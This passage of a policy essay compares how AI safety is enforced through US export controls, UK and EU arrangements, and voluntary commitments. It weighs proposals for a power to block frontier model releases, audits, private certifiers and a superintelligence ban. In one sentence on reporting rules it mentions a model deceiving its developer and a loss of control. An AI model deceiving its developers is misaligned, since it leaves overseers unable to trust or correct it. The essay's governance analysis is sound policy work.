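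It isn't clear that Britain ever chose this bargain. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the companies developing the most powerful models, and Ritchie argues in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that the government should now keep that promise. When an MP asked in Parliament whether voluntary commitments through the institute were enough, a minister pointed instead to existing rules on how people use AI. The EU may test the bargain better. If developers become less open with the AI Office now that it can fine them, evaluators will have good reason to avoid such powers.

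### Old statutes, rivalry and borders

The American government's strongest powers come from laws that predate the current AI boom. The Defense Production Act dates from 1950, and the export-control and supply-chain statutes from 2018. An administration can use these powers without a new vote in Congress, but it would need one to set up a licensing system for frontier models.

This explanation fits the American evidence well, but the age of the laws alone doesn't account for how quickly officials enforce them. The Federal Trade Commission Act dates from 1914, yet the commission was still collecting documents three months after the Hugging Face intrusion. Security law is faster mainly because officials can act before they prove their case, and courts have less room to intervene afterwards. Officials can also treat similar companies differently. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly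 had no plans to extend export controls like those imposed on Anthropic to other models with comparable cyber abilities.

Companies and governments also fear losing a race. Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping its promise to pause, and President Trump postponed the executive order on testing because he worried about America's lead. But ten days after he eventually signed it, his administration's export-control letter forced two of the country's most advanced models offline. Fear of losing may therefore do more to prevent permanent rules, which would slow every American developer, than to prevent an emergency order against one of them.

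Britain has little leverage because it can't easily give orders to a company in San Francisco. The EU has more because it controls access to a large market. Many of the leading developers are based in the United States, so borders don't explain why most safety work is weakly enforced there. Existing security law and fear of losing the AI race explain more.

### Whether voluntary rules are as weak as they look

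A pledge without a penalty can still have force if the government could impose something worse. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf described parties as negotiating in the "shadow of hierarchy" when they bargain freely but know that the state can decide for them if they fail to agree. In *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (2008), Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert applied this idea to voluntary agreements in the European plastics and paper industries, and found that the threat of legislation helped lead companies to regulate themselves.

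On this view, scoring a voluntary framework and a security statute separately is a mistake, because the statute may be the reason companies follow the framework. OpenAI's decision to restrict GPT-5.6 two weeks after the export-control letter to Anthropic fits this view. The head of the export-control bureau later said that developers tempted to skip the voluntary review now know what tools he has, which also fits.

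The theory also implies that companies will do less when the threat fades. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card after Trump revoked Biden's executive order, and the following year Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Competition could explain both events equally well. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview in April 2026 fits the theory less well, because nobody appears to have threatened to block that model.

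To encourage safety, a threat also has to depend on how safely a company behaves, but Anthropic received the export-control letter even though it had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards. Fear of regulation may have helped create the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, but its members did not cut their emissions faster than other companies did.

Another objection is that the strongest powers were never meant to make AI safe, so their lack of safety expertise is unsurprising. The Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company kept limits on military use. China's regulator mostly checks political and social content, and export controls exist to keep technology from foreign adversaries. Comparing these powers with a developer's biological-weapons tests is somewhat misplaced because they serve different purposes.

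This objection is largely right about procurement bans and Chinese content rules. It is less convincing about the June export-control order, which officials justified by citing a flaw in a model's safeguards and lifted after CAISI had tested a fix. For the 18 days the order was in force, a trade law served as a safety law, but without the published standard or right of appeal that a safety law would normally have.

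Some arrangements already combine technical expertise with legal enforcement, so the split between them isn't inevitable. Under SB 53, developers write technical rules and the state can penalise them for breaking those rules. Illinois will add outside auditors in 2028. Under OpenAI's undertakings to two attorneys general, its nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release. However, the state penalties are small, and the committee's independence depends on a few people.

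### Proposals for a power to block release

Several proposals would bring technical judgment and legal force closer together. They differ most in who could stop a model.

| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Supporters | Main objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government power to block | An agency, perhaps through a court | Amodei and Anthropic | The rules could protect the largest developers |
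| Mandatory audits before release | An auditor whose approval the law requires | Legislators have so far backed yearly audits, as in Illinois | Slow or shallow reviews, and too few qualified auditors |
| Licensed private regulators | Nobody directly, but developers without a certificate get no liability protection | Dean Ball | Regulators could compete by being lenient |
| Ban on superintelligence | Federal authorities enforcing the ban | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | It could outlaw useful AI that already exists |

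Amodei's essay, published on June 10, 2026, uses aviation as its template. An independent body would test AI models for risks in four areas: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could "block or deter" the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks.

Anthropic (2026) gives the details in its *Advanced AI Framework*, published with the essay. The rules would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research and development. An agency could act if:

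1. the developer had not completed and published the required reports or evaluation;
2. the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
3. the evaluator had too little time or access;
4. the developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with the safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the developer fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. To prevent favouritism, Anthropic suggests that the agency should have to apply the same standards to every developer and might have to go to court for each remedy. In an emergency it could act before going to court, but the measure would lapse unless a court upheld it within a set period. Anthropic presents these as options that legislators can combine and says they could start with something lighter,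 which is more cautious than the essay's call for a power to block.

The June export-control order would probably have failed these tests because it rested on the Commerce Department's own evaluation of the risks, and under Anthropic's suggested limits an agency could not act on its own assessment. This limit could also be a weakness, because if a researcher found a dangerous flaw a week after release, the agency might have to wait for the developer or the evaluator to revise its assessment before acting.

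Anthropic's proposal also leaves open part of the gap that the Hugging Face intrusion exposed. Unlike SB 53, it would make the theft of a model's weights reportable even if nobody was hurt. But a loss of control would still be reportable only if it caused death or injury, or if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The most common suspicion is regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the companies it supervises. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic wanted strict rules to lock in its own dominance. The revenue and spending thresholds partly reduce this concern because they exempt most startups. But large developers could still influence the tests, and a company approaching the threshold would face a large new cost just as it began to compete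 with those developers.

Regulation also reduces innovation. Amodei concedes that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and complains that drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through American and European regulation. AI reviews would have to be far quicker, since developers replace their models within months. The developer in the earlier example earns $200 million a month from a model, so a three-month review would cost it $600 million, as much as the EU's maximum fine.

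OpenAI made a milder proposal eight days before Anthropic's. It also includes an evaluator, but the evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The institute adds that most of what OpenAI's system needs to work does not exist yet, and that policymakers would have to build much of it.

A law could instead require developers to pass an audit before each release. The laws and bills so far are less strict. Illinois requires a yearly audit, and Massachusetts legislators have considered the same. Anthropic broke with its peers over the Massachusetts bill, whose opponents warned of "fragmented oversight" across the country (PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*). A yearly audit can miss a model that a developer trains and releases between audits. Auditing every release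 would close that gap, but it would require many more skilled auditors, and rushed auditors could certify a dangerous model.

Auditors also need independence from the companies that hire them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that safety claims still rest on tests run by developers or by vendors they choose, and proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. Anthropic suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, so companies can't choose a lenient one.

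Licensed private regulators would rely more on incentives. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be optional, but certified developers would get protection from injury and damage claims when customers misuse their models. Ball argues that a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, and that competing bodies could try different methods.

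Ball would regulate companies as a whole because models change almost weekly and a threshold written for one generation soon fits later ones badly. A certifier could then examine models that a company uses only internally, which many current rules barely cover. The liability protection would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face intrusion, since no customer misused anything, and it would leave consumer-protection law in place.

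Private regulators might compete for business by asking less of developers. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against this, but a careless developer could decline to join. Victims of misuse would lose a claim against certified companies, so the quality of the certificate matters a great deal. Anthropic, by contrast, says that complying with a federal system should not give a developer immunity under state law.

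The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to a November article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Its supporters would not have to trust an evaluator to recognise a safe superintelligence, because nobody could lawfully build one. The ban would still need a workable definition of the precursors, and Reason objects that the bill would criminalise some of today's AI. A national ban also wouldn't bind developers in China. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.
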